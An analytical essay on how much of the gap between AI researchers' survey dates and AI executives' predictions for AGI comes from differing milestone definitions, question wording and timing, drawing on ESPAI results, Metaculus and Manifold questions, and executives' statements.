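# How much of the gap between researchers' and executives' AGI dates remains when the milestone is the same

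## The three sources and the dates they give

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for an AI system that could do most or all of the intellectual work people do. Surveys of researchers about when it will arrive go back to at least 2009, and current estimates range from next year to the next century. The dates compared most often come from three groups: AI researchers who reply to surveys, forecasters on public prediction platforms, and the heads of the companies that build the most capable systems. Researchers tend to give the latest dates and company heads the earliest.

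### Who gives the dates

The researchers' figures come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the team invited about 20,000 people to the 2023 round. It wrote to everyone it could find contact details for who had published the previous year at five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and 2,778 of them (about 15%) replied. If anything, the sample leans slightly towards late dates, because people who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI sooner than others did but were only 84% as likely as the average invitee to answer.

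The AI researchers surveyed know the technology but may lack skill in forecasting, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues concede in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The survey covers two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

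Metaculus is a website that combines probability forecasts from members of the public, who can revise them at any time, into a community estimate. Its members have a good record of forecasting political and economic events a few months or years away. Nobody knows whether that skill carries over to something as unlike past events as AGI. Around 1,800 people have forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), which sets four test conditions, including one in robotics. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers-advice charity, points out that people who choose to forecast on such a question are probably unusually interested in AI.

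Nobody surveys the executives in this way. Their dates come from essays, interviews and posts, and the most frequently cited are those of Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI. 80,000 Hours reported that in January 2025 company leaders were saying AGI was two to five years away. It noted the obvious reasons to discount this estimate, which are that these leaders use such claims to raise money and that people who expect little from AI don't become heads of AI companies. But they also see the next generation of systems before anyone else does.

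The executives' dates refer to different milestones. In the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that "powerful AI" could arrive as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. He defined it as a system that surpasses top human experts in most fields and works autonomously through a computer. Hassabis told reporters in March 2025 that AGI was five to ten years off. Altman gave a date for a narrower milestone in October 2025. According to a TechCrunch headline that Metaculus displayed beside the question written by Anthony (2020), Altman promised that OpenAI would have a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, a forecast that AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks as missed.

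### Medians, modes and "as early as"

Some of these remarks name a single year, but a full forecast spreads probability over many years. In ESPAI, each respondent gives three points on such a spread, for example a 10% chance of HLMI within five years, 50% within twenty and 90% within sixty. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and then average the curves. They use gamma distributions, which start at the present and can trail off far into the future. The year at which the averaged curve crosses 50% is the median year that gets quoted. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, stresses that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

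A median year is easily misread as the year in which the forecaster expects the thing to happen. In the 2023 survey the combined curve for HLMI reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, and 80,000 Hours puts the 25% point in the early 2030s. A very simple model comes close to all three figures. Suppose that each year carries the same chance of HLMI, given that it has not yet arrived. The probability of arrival within *t* years is then

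P(*t*) = 1 − e^(−λ*t*), with λ = ln 2 / 24 ≈ 0.029,

where 24 is the number of years from 2023 to the median. This gives 10% after 3.6 years and 25% after ten, which means 2027 and 2033. On this curve the most likely single year (the mode) is the very first one, at just under 3%, and every later year is a little less likely than the one before. The median still falls 24 years out. Someone who held exactly this view could say without contradiction that next year was the likeliest year for HLMI and that it would probably not come before the mid-2040s.

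The Metaculus forecasts are lopsided in the same way. In late October 2025 the community's median was June 2033, and the middle half of the probability ran from October 2028 to June 2045. That range starts less than five years before the median and ends twelve years after it. In an older snapshot of the question, the median was April 2030 and 1.7% of the probability fell after 2199. The forecasts stretch further on the late side because AGI can't arrive before the forecast is made, but there is no limit to how late it could arrive.

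Amodei's "as early as" 2026 gives a date near the start of a distribution without giving its median. Similarly, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported experts as saying that superintelligent AI may arrive "as soon as next year", but the headline didn't commit anyone to a median of 2027. If Amodei meant a 10% chance by 2026, the right comparison is with the researchers' own 10% years, which are 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL, one and eleven years later. Compared with the researchers' medians, his date is 21 years earlier for HLMI and 90 years earlier for FAOL. His phrase doesn't settle which comparison is fair, and much of the apparent disagreement between executives and researchers depends on that choice.

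80,000 Hours tries to get around this problem by comparing the years by which each group gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving. It lists 2026 for company leaders, 2027 for Metaculus as of January 2025, and about 2032 for researchers, which leaves researchers and executives only about six years apart. The 2026 date is uncertain because the leaders gave a range of years without probabilities, and 80,000 Hours appears to have treated the early end of that range as the 25% point.

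### The headline dates and the raw gaps

The table lists each date with the month in which it was current. Where someone gave a number of years, the date shown is that many years after that month.

| Source | Milestone | Date | Kind of date | When given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI (Grace and colleagues) | HLMI: every task | 2047 | Median | October 2023 |
| ESPAI (Grace and colleagues) | FAOL: every occupation | 2116 | Median | October 2023 |
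| Metaculus (80,000 Hours) | First general AI system, four tests | 2033 | Median | February 2026 |
| Company leaders as a group (80,000 Hours) | AGI, no fixed definition | 2027–2030 | Range, no probability | January 2025 |
| Amodei | Powerful AI | 2026 | "As early as" | October 2024 |
| Hassabis | AGI | 2030–2035 | Range, no probability | March 2025 |
| Altman | A "legitimate AI researcher" at OpenAI | 2028 | Deadline | October 2025 |
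| Musk (AI Forecast Ledger) | AI smarter than any human | End of 2025 | Deadline, missed | 2024 |

By mid-March 2026, the Metaculus median had moved slightly, to September 2032, according to a copy of the question page stored by Longterm Wiki.

The raw gap is the difference between two published dates, each under its own definition. The researchers' HLMI median is 17 to 20 years later than the dates in the company leaders' range, and their FAOL median is 86 to 89 years later, so the raw gap between researchers and executives depends on which survey question one quotes. The February 2026 Metaculus median is much closer to the executives' dates, falling three to six years after the leaders' range, 14 years before the HLMI median and 83 years before the FAOL median. Hassabis hardly fits with the other executives on this measure, because his range ends two years after the Metaculus median.

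The largest gap within any one source is the 69 years between the two ESPAI medians. Both medians come from the same pool of researchers, surveyed in the same three weeks, and Grace and colleagues describe the two milestones as quite similar. The 69-year gap is more than three times the distance between the researchers' HLMI date and any date in the company leaders' range. If changing the question can move one group's answer by 69 years, a 20-year difference between two groups who answered different questions is weak evidence that they disagree about AI.

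Definitions also change when people repeat the numbers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports the 69-year difference correctly but describes HLMI as AI that can carry out most human professions about as well as a typical human. ESPAI respondents saw a far more demanding definition, which required machines to do *every* task both better and more cheaply than humans. A reader who relied on the review's wording would therefore mistake the researchers' 2047 date for a forecast of much less capable AI.

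### Answers from different years

Even if all the sources used the same definition, the dates in the table could not be compared directly, because the researchers answered in October 2023 and the Metaculus forecasters in February 2026. Forecasts had already shifted a lot over a shorter period. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, during which ChatGPT was released, the HLMI median moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, and the FAOL median moved 48 years earlier.

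Researchers' forecasts have not shifted at a steady rate, so a constant yearly adjustment can't reliably correct for the time since their last survey. From 2016 to 2022, the HLMI median moved only one year, from 2061 to 2060. If researchers' views have since shifted as much as they did in 2022–23, their median would now be around 2034, one year after the February 2026 Metaculus figure and four to seven years after the dates company leaders give. If their views have shifted only as much as they did in 2016–22, almost the whole raw gap remains.

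Researchers' dates seem to have moved earlier since 2023. AI Impacts has released results from its 2024 round under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the 18 months to October 2026. AI experts, superforecasters (people selected for an accurate record in forecasting tournaments) and the general public had all expected less progress than occurred. People who learn that they underestimated progress usually move their dates earlier, so the 2023 medians are probably later than the dates researchers would give today, though it is hard to say by how much.

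Platform forecasts can also move later. The Metaculus median was about fifty years away in 2020 and within a decade by early 2025. Over the following year, the median and the 25% point both rose by two years. A comparison in January 2025 would therefore have shown Metaculus closer to the executives than one in February 2026, even though no one's definition had changed.

A subtler difficulty is that a forecast date can move later even if nobody changes their mind. In October 2023, the constant-chance curve has its median 24 years away, in 2047. If HLMI has not arrived three years later and the yearly chance is unchanged, the median is still 24 years away, but the date is now 2050. The problem is easier to see in executives' dates, because "two to five years" means 2027 to 2030 when a company head says it in January 2025 and 2029 to 2032 when the same person repeats it two years later. Converting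 between a number of years and a date therefore requires knowing the month in which the forecaster spoke.

Forecasts can differ widely even when the definition of AGI is the same. In 2022, 33 superforecasters using the definition in the Metaculus question gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2048. In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027. That 21-year difference is as large as the raw gap between researchers and executives. Some of it must come from who was answering and some from what happened in the intervening years, but we cannot tell from these two figures alone how much each contributed.

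A clean comparison would ask every group about the same milestone and the same point on the distribution, in the same month. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the source of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, comes close to this for experts, superforecasters and the public. The executives' dates have to be matched less directly. The residual gap is the difference that remains once the milestone is the same for everyone. How much of the 20-year gap between researchers and executives, and of the 90-year gap, comes from different definitions, and how much from disagreement about AI?

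## What each milestone requires of an AI system

Differences in how the milestones are worded explain part of the gap. The survey questions cover all human work, the forecasting platforms set a few tests, and most executives describe a kind of system without saying how to recognise it.

### The two survey milestones

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the text that respondents saw, which adds details to the short definitions of HLMI and FAOL. FAOL is reached once machines capable of each occupation could be built, even if nobody has built them. Both questions exclude work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

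Both questions also include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so the answers are feasibility dates, which mark when AI could do the work, whether or not anyone has deployed it. The survey is less clear about how close to a working product a "feasible" machine has to be. For 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, AI Impacts explained that a task is feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could automate it in under a year if it chose to. The HLMI and FAOL questions don't include that explanation.

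Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption". Someone who expects a war to halt research for decades has to set that expectation aside when estimating a date for HLMI, but not for FAOL. Neither question specifies which human workers the machines have to beat. "Better than human workers" could mean better than the average electrician or the best one, and the second reading makes the milestone much harder to reach.

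### Tests on the forecasting platforms

Metaculus has two AGI questions, each with its own short list of tests. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set the easier list. According to the copy in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), one system has to do four things that a typical college-educated person could do easily:

- hold a conversation well enough to win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for a program that judges can't tell from a person in typed chat;
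- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that readers resolve by common sense;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

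The other question drops the word "weakly", and it is the one behind the Metaculus dates in the earlier table. According to the copy on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, its four conditions are harder, and only some humans need be able to meet them:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions and try to unmask the machine;
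- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions when fitted with suitable robotic parts;
- answer at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject, and 90% on average, in a large question set compiled by the researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS at the first attempt.

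In both cases, a single "unified" system must pass all the tests. It must be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe its progress while it builds the car. A set of specialist programs, each trained for one test, would not count.

The two questions have nearly the same rules for deciding when someone has succeeded. Either a public demonstration or a confident and credible statement from the developers is enough. On the easier question, a panel of the question's author and two AI experts votes if there is a dispute. On the harder one, such a panel can also settle the matter by itself, and Metaculus staff judge whether the Turing test was well designed. These rules produce something close to a recognition date, the date when a named group or judge agrees that the milestone has been reached. But the panel can backdate its verdict, because the date that counts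 is the day somebody first described the system in public.

Manifold also has a simpler contract of its own, *AGI When?*, on the year in which an AI will exist that could pass a high-quality adversarial Turing test. More than a thousand people have traded on it. For details of the test, it refers them to another Metaculus question and to a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Traders on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* debated whether AGI should mean passing such a test or being a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that a company could hire in place of an employee who works from home. They agreed that passing a long, adversarial Turing test was necessary but disagreed on whether it was sufficient. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* required "industry experts" to agree that a system had met the Metaculus conditions. One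 trader declined to bet on those terms, saying that industry experts are biased.

### How the executives describe AGI

The term AGI caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces it to researchers who thought their field focused too much on single tasks such as chess. The term described a goal but didn't specify what a system had to do to meet it.

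Among the executives, Amodei describes his milestone in the most detail. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he avoids the term "AGI" as imprecise and instead describes "powerful AI", which is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can use everything available to a person working at a computer, more skilfully than the most capable humans. It can work alone on tasks that last days or weeks, asking for clarification where necessary. It has no body, but it can operate existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The computing power used to train it is enough to run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

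Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* repeated this definition unchanged in January 2026, but Anthropic's statements have been looser. The company told the White House that it expected systems "matching or exceeding" Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines in late 2026 or early 2027, whereas Amodei had said "as early as 2026". A later Anthropic page refers to systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners "in many fields". A forecast for either of these versions should be at least as early as one for Amodei's original.

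OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Like the survey questions, this definition is about work, but it covers most work rather than all of it. Hassabis has described AGI in interviews as a system with all the cognitive capabilities people have. AI Forecast Ledger summarized Musk's milestone as AI smarter than any human, with no reference to tasks or costs.

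The table compares the nine milestones.

| Milestone | Tasks or occupations | Physical work | Human level to beat | Cost | Feasibility, deployment or recognition | Who decides | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task | Included | "Human workers", average or best not stated | Cheaper than people | Feasibility | Nobody | Science continues without major disruption |
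| FAOL | Every occupation | Included | As for HLMI | Cheaper than people | Feasibility | Nobody | None |
| Metaculus, weakly general | Four tests | None | Typical college-educated person | None | Recognition, backdated to first public description | Developers, or a panel of three | Single system; few SAT exams in training |
| Metaculus, general | Four tests | Model car assembly | Fixed scores that some people could reach | None | Recognition, backdated to first public description | Developers, a panel of three, Metaculus staff for the Turing test | Single system |
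| Manifold, *AGI When?* | One test, conversation | None | Passing for a person | None | System exists | Market's creator | None |
| Powerful AI | Most fields, all computer-based tasks | Only through existing machines | The most capable people | None, but enough computing for millions of copies | System exists | Nobody named | Works alone for days or weeks |
| OpenAI charter | Most economically valuable work | Not stated | "Humans", average or best not stated | None | System exists | Nobody named | Highly autonomous |
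| Hassabis | All cognitive capabilities | Not stated | People in general | None | System exists | Nobody named | None |
| Musk | Not stated | Not stated | The smartest person | None | System exists | Nobody named | None |

None of the nine milestones requires anyone to deploy the system, so forecasts of mass unemployment or of AI's share of the economy would be about different outcomes.

### One firm rule for comparing milestones

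Milestone A entails milestone B if nothing could reach A without also having reached B, in the way that running a marathon entails running ten kilometres. Every future in which A has arrived by 2040 is then also a future in which B has arrived by 2040. If T(A) and T(B) are the years of arrival,

P(T(A) ≤ *t*) ≤ P(T(B) ≤ *t*) for every year *t*.

If reaching milestone A means also having reached milestone B, a coherent forecaster can't give A a higher probability than B by any date. A's median year therefore can't be earlier than B's, and the same is true of the 10% year or any other percentile. If every respondent in a survey follows this rule, the average of their probability curves does too. The rule doesn't determine how far apart the two dates should be, and it doesn't apply between people with different beliefs, so an optimist's date for A can be earlier than a pessimist's date for B.

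The survey's medians appear to break this rule. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and FAOL requires only that such machines *could* be built. HLMI therefore seems to entail FAOL, and the FAOL date should be the same or earlier. The researchers' median for FAOL is 69 years later. Grace and colleagues call the result surprising, though they don't quite claim strict entailment, only that reaching HLMI would mean FAOL had already arrived or was close. Different people gave the 1,714 answers about HLMI and the 774 about FAOL, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. But the survey assigned the questions at random, so the two groups' beliefs about AI shouldn't differ by decades.

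One possible excuse is the assumption of undisrupted science, which applies only to HLMI. A forecast made under an assumption can be earlier than one made without it, even for a harder milestone. The size of the disruption this would take is easy to work out. If HLMI entails FAOL, then

P(FAOL by 2037) ≥ P(no disruption by 2037) × P(HLMI by 2037, given no disruption).

The researchers put the left-hand side at 10%. They gave HLMI a 25% chance by the early 2030s, so the last term is at least 25%. The chance of no disruption can then be at most 0.10 / 0.25 = 40%. If we treat the researchers as one forecaster, they would need to have thought a serious disruption to science within 14 years was about 60% likely. Few people believe that, so most of the 69 years must come from how respondents understood the two questions.

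### Which milestones the rule puts in order

OpenAI's definition is the clearest case among the executives'. Machines that beat people at every task also beat them at most economically valuable work, so HLMI entails AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it, provided we read both as feasibility dates. FAOL entails it for the same reason. A researcher who dates HLMI to 2047 should therefore date OpenAI's AGI to 2047 or earlier. If Altman and the researchers disagree by 20 years under their own definitions, some of that disagreement may disappear once both use the charter's, since the change should move the researchers' dates earlier or leave them the same.

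Powerful AI doesn't entail HLMI, because a system without a body can't wire a house. Amodei suggests that it could design robots for itself, but the definition doesn't require that anyone has built them. Whether HLMI entails powerful AI depends on whether "human workers" means average workers or the best ones. If machines only have to beat the average worker, HLMI could arrive with an AI that writes better than most novelists but worse than the best, which would fall short of powerful AI. If they have to beat the best worker at every task, HLMI would meet Amodei's standard of skill, leaving only his requirements for speed and number of copies. On the average-worker reading, neither milestone entails the other, so a forecaster could consistently put either one first.

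Powerful AI and the charter's AGI also can't be ranked by how much they require, because the charter's definition depends on the makeup of the economy. An AI that outperforms everyone at computer-based work would meet that definition only if such work makes up more than half of economically valuable work, or if the AI could do enough of the rest by controlling machines.

A system could pass the Metaculus question on "general" AI and still fail the easier one on "weakly general" AI, because the harder question doesn't include an Atari game or limit the number of SAT exams in the training data. Hardly anyone would expect this to happen, but that is a judgement about how AI develops rather than a logical consequence of the criteria.

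HLMI nearly entails Metaculus's general AI, because it would mean machines could build a model car, answer exam questions and write programs better than people. But the survey allows different machines to do different tasks, whereas Metaculus requires a single system. Passing for human might also count as something at which humans have an intrinsic advantage, which the survey asks respondents to ignore. These gaps are small, so a forecaster who placed Metaculus's general AI long after HLMI would need to explain why. Metaculus's general AI does not entail HLMI, because a system could pass all four tests and still be unable to perform surgery or run a company.

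Musk's and Hassabis's descriptions are too loose for a firm ordering. On the strict reading of "human workers", HLMI probably entails both.

### Too strict and too loose

The most common complaint about the Metaculus definition is that it is both too strict and too loose. 80,000 Hours considers it too strict because it requires general robotic skills. Robotics lagged behind other AI at the time of this criticism, so the model car requirement could delay the date until long after AI could do remote jobs or help with science. 80,000 Hours also considers the definition too loose because it doesn't test whether a system can work towards a goal over a long period or come up with new scientific ideas. An AI might meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

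These two faults don't cancel out, because the Metaculus date depends on whichever condition AI meets last. Removing the car would make the date earlier only if the car is the last condition met, and adding a month of independent work would make it later only if AI would manage that after everything else on the list. Making both changes could move the date either way, depending on which of the two takes longer.

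The weakly general question shows how one odd condition can dominate a forecast. In February 2026, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported a tally by Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, in which three of the four conditions had been met and only the Atari game remained. He credited the Winograd schemas to GPT-3, the SAT to GPT-4 and the conversation test to GPT-4.5, so the tally didn't show that any single system had passed even three. The forecast therefore depends partly on whether anyone tests one model on a video game from 1984, which AI companies have little commercial reason to do.

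Some forecasters seem to doubt that the harder question captures AGI. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* resolves based on whether the market's creator will feel comfortable calling the system that eventually meets the criteria AGI. In an April 2026 copy, traders gave a 76% chance that the criteria would turn out too weak, but only seven people had traded, so the figure is weak evidence.

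### Which corrections narrow the gap

The entailment rule gives the direction of each correction to the researchers' date, but not its size. Dropping a requirement that HLMI has and an executive's milestone lacks can only move the researchers' date earlier and narrow the gap, while adding a requirement found only in the executive's milestone can only move it later and widen the gap.

The word "every" probably does the most to make the researchers' date later, because HLMI isn't reached until the last task can be automated, however obscure that task is. Suppose two tasks each have a 50% chance of being automated by 2035. If they are independent, the chance that both are automated by then is 25%, and for ten such tasks it is about 0.1%. Real tasks aren't independent, since the same advance in AI tends to make many of them possible to automate, but the date for all tasks can still be much later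 than the date for most. Replacing "every task" with the charter's "most economically valuable work" should therefore narrow the gap, perhaps by a lot.

Dropping physical work from the milestone also narrows the gap, but possibly by less than one would expect. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, six of the 39 tasks had median dates more than ten years away, and only one of those, wiring a new house (17 years), was physical. Researchers expected a high-quality machine learning paper to take 19 years, publishable mathematical theorems 22 and a famous unsolved problem in mathematics 27. When the survey asked for an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the largest group of answers (91) fell under computing and mathematics and the next largest (77) under the sciences. Many researchers evidently thought in 2023 that intellectual work would take longest to automate, so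 a milestone that excludes physical work would still include most of what they expected to be difficult.

The cost condition has a smaller effect in the same direction. An AI that could do any job, but only at ten times a human worker's wage, would not be HLMI, although it might be powerful AI. But Amodei also requires that one company's training hardware can run millions of copies of the system, so each copy is unlikely to be very expensive.

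Matching the milestones on skill, however, could widen the gap. Amodei's standard is an AI better than the most capable people, and researchers would give later dates for that if they had read "human workers" as average workers. The researchers' dates also assume that science continues undisrupted, while the executives' dates do not. Removing that assumption would make the researchers' dates later, and adding it to the executives' dates would make those earlier, so the gap widens either way. Amodei does set a different condition, that AI's progress continues on its current trend, and on that condition expects AI to be "better than humans at essentially everything" within a few years at most. That is much nearer to HLMI than to the formal definition of powerful AI, at least for intellectual work. Moving to a broader milestone would therefore not push Amodei's date back by decades, and its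 difference from the researchers' 2047 has to come largely from beliefs about AI.

Metaculus's date would move later, towards the researchers', if its question required every human task instead of four tests. It would move earlier if the question asked when such a system became feasible rather than when it was publicly disclosed, but probably only by months, since companies seldom keep a major system secret for years.

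It is harder to tell when an executive's milestone has been met, because executives can declare success by their own standards. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. It also lists results that OpenAI reported for Astra, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark and 72.6% on a test of operating a computer. A system with these results might meet a milestone that covers "most fields" but not one that covers "every task".

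Outside observers were less convinced. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported warnings from independent researchers that the record scores relied on heavily optimised prompts. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) called Astra "proto-AGI", partly because it had not shown superiority at most economically valuable work, which is almost word for word the standard in OpenAI's charter. If executives are forecasting when they will feel able to announce AGI, holding them to the charter's standard would move their dates later and closer to the researchers'.

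## Wording experiments inside the researcher surveys

AI Impacts assigns ESPAI's questions to respondents at random, so if the average answers to two questions differ by more than sampling noise, the questions caused the difference.

### How the experiment works

Two of the random splits in the 2023 round matter here. In the first, some respondents got the HLMI question and others got the FAOL question. Grace and colleagues assigned more respondents to the questions they considered important or in need of a large sample, so HLMI has more than twice as many answers as FAOL.

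The second split determined how respondents gave their answers. Half got the fixed-probabilities version and wrote down how many years it would take for the chance of the milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half got the fixed-years version and wrote down the chance that the milestone would arrive within 10, 20 and 50 years. (For HLMI the last period was 40 years, a mistake from an earlier round that the team kept so the results would stay comparable.) Each person had the same version throughout the survey.

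Participants received $50 or could give the money to charity. The team chose this after a pilot that offered payment to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%, in which the group offered payment replied much more often. Even so, only 15% of the people with working addresses took part. This is a real weakness for estimating what AI researchers in general think, but it does much less harm to the experiment, because the survey split people at random after they opened it, so nonresponse affected every group alike. People could still have biased the comparison by dropping out once they saw their questions, but AI Impacts found that 95% of those who answered anything reached the last page, and that on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it.

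Before fitting any curves, the team discarded sets of probabilities that fell over time, an error 196 people made. It read "2033" as ten years and "never" as 100 million years. It then gave the two versions of the question equal weight when averaging the fitted curves, so every headline date from ESPAI combines answers to both.

### The same gap in three surveys

The 2023 result also appeared in other survey rounds. The table shows the dates from three rounds, taken from the 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues.

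| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| FAOL, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Years between the 50% dates | 77 | 104 | 69 |
| Answers on HLMI / FAOL | 259 / 97 | 461 / 202 | 1,714 / 774 |

Only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016, few enough for bad luck to explain a good deal. The later rounds had twice and then eight times as many, and FAOL still came out many decades later than HLMI. The 10% dates are much closer together, between 10 and 21 years apart. (The journal version by Grace and colleagues has 2136 instead of 2138 for FAOL in 2016, which would make that year's gap 75 years.)

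Between 2022 and 2023, the median wait for HLMI fell from 38 years to 24, and the median wait for FAOL fell from 142 years to 93. The FAOL median moved much further in years, but both waits fell by a little over a third. FAOL respondents seem to have taken in the same news about AI as HLMI respondents and applied it to a wait nearly four times as long.

AI Impacts wrote that the 2024 round put advanced AI "sooner than we thought", but the ratio between the waits for FAOL and HLMI may not have changed. If that round again shortened both waits by the same share, the gap in years would shrink, but the wait for FAOL would still be about four times as long.

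Respondents' backgrounds affect the answers far less than the wording does. In the preprint, the largest gap between groups on HLMI was 11 years, between respondents who took their first degree in Asia and everyone else. Neither years in the field nor citation count had a significant effect. Expanding the 2023 round from two publication venues to six also made little difference, since authors from the original two gave answers very similar to those of the full sample.

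### Naming a year or naming a probability

The second split also changed the dates substantially. Respondents asked to name a year for each probability put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, while those asked to name a probability for each year put it 34 years away, in 2057. Asking for probabilities at fixed years also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

Both groups read the same definition of the milestone, so it can't explain the difference in their answers. The two versions of the question are also mathematically equivalent. A forecast that crosses 50% after 17 years must be above 50% at 20 years, but people asked for the chance at 20 years gave 35% on average.

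Adamczewski tabulated the answers as respondents entered them, before any curve fitting. The table below gives the median answer to each question, first in years and then as probabilities.

| | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5 years | 20 years | 50 years | 10% | 30% | 50% |
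| FAOL | 40 years | 70 years | 100 years | 0% | 2% | 10% |

The median respondent asked for years gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance after 20 years, while the median respondent asked for probabilities gave it a 50% chance after 40 years. For full automation of labor (FAOL), answers to the two versions are closer where they can be compared, with a 10% chance after 40 years in one and 50 years in the other.

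The effect also appears for single occupations. In the fixed-years version, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043. In the other version, about 85% of respondents expected the chance to reach 50% by 2043.

Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate. One plausible cause is that the years in the question act as a hint. A respondent who sees 10, 20 and 50 years may take ten years to mean "soon" and give it a low probability, whatever the milestone. A respondent who sees only percentages has no such scale, but may feel some pressure to give a modest number of years for the 10% answer. Wording effects can be much larger. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates who first saw the odds of other rare events, such as death by lightning, gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly six orders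 of magnitude lower than those who hadn't.

The fixed-probabilities version is probably fairer for a comparison with executives, because company heads are asked when AGI will arrive and reply with a year or a number of years. A researchers' date of 2040 is 10 to 13 years later than the 2027–2030 range that company leaders gave. About seven years of the usual 17-to-20-year gap therefore come only from mixing in answers of a different form.

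Adamczewski's figures also show that some researchers' timelines are as short as the executives'. In the fixed-probabilities version, the 15% of respondents with the earliest dates gave HLMI a 50% chance within seven years, or by 2030. That is within the company leaders' range, even though HLMI is at least as demanding a milestone as AGI in OpenAI's charter. The 15% with the latest dates thought HLMI would not reach a 50% chance for 50 years or more. Researchers seem only partly aware of this spread. When the team asked some of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% "a lot".

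### Why FAOL comes so much later

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what accounts for the gap. They note that, besides the definitions, the question blocks differ in the assumption of undisrupted science and in the questions that lead up to FAOL. Their preprint also included two guesses based on pretesting the questions. People may have physical work in mind when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks, or they may estimate when machines *will* take over the jobs instead of when machines could.

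The assumption about science can't be the main reason. For it to explain the fitted curves, researchers would have had to think a serious disruption within 14 years was about 60% likely. The unfitted answers would require an even higher probability. Respondents who gave probabilities put the chance of FAOL within ten years at 6.0% on average, and the chance of HLMI at 18.3%, so the chance of a disruption by 2033 would have to be at least 1 − 6.0 / 18.3, or about 67%.

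A preference for human workers may also explain some of the late dates, but hardly a gap of 69 years. Respondents may have thought of jobs that people will always want a human to do, such as priest or nanny, even though both questions tell them to ignore that kind of advantage. If so, one would expect late dates for retail salespeople, since many customers like dealing with a person, but that job got some of the earlier dates. One would also expect respondents to name caring and ceremonial jobs as the last to go. The most common suggestions were instead in computing, mathematics and the sciences, two categories with 168 answers in total. A wish for human contact could matter in all of the next three categories, which were healthcare practitioners (56 answers), management (49), and the arts, media and sport (39), but these add up to only 144.

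Physical work doesn't explain the late FAOL dates any better. Respondents expected machines to wire a new house sooner than they expected HLMI. If manual jobs made FAOL so late, more people should have named plumbers or builders as the last jobs to be automated, but construction isn't among the five most common categories.

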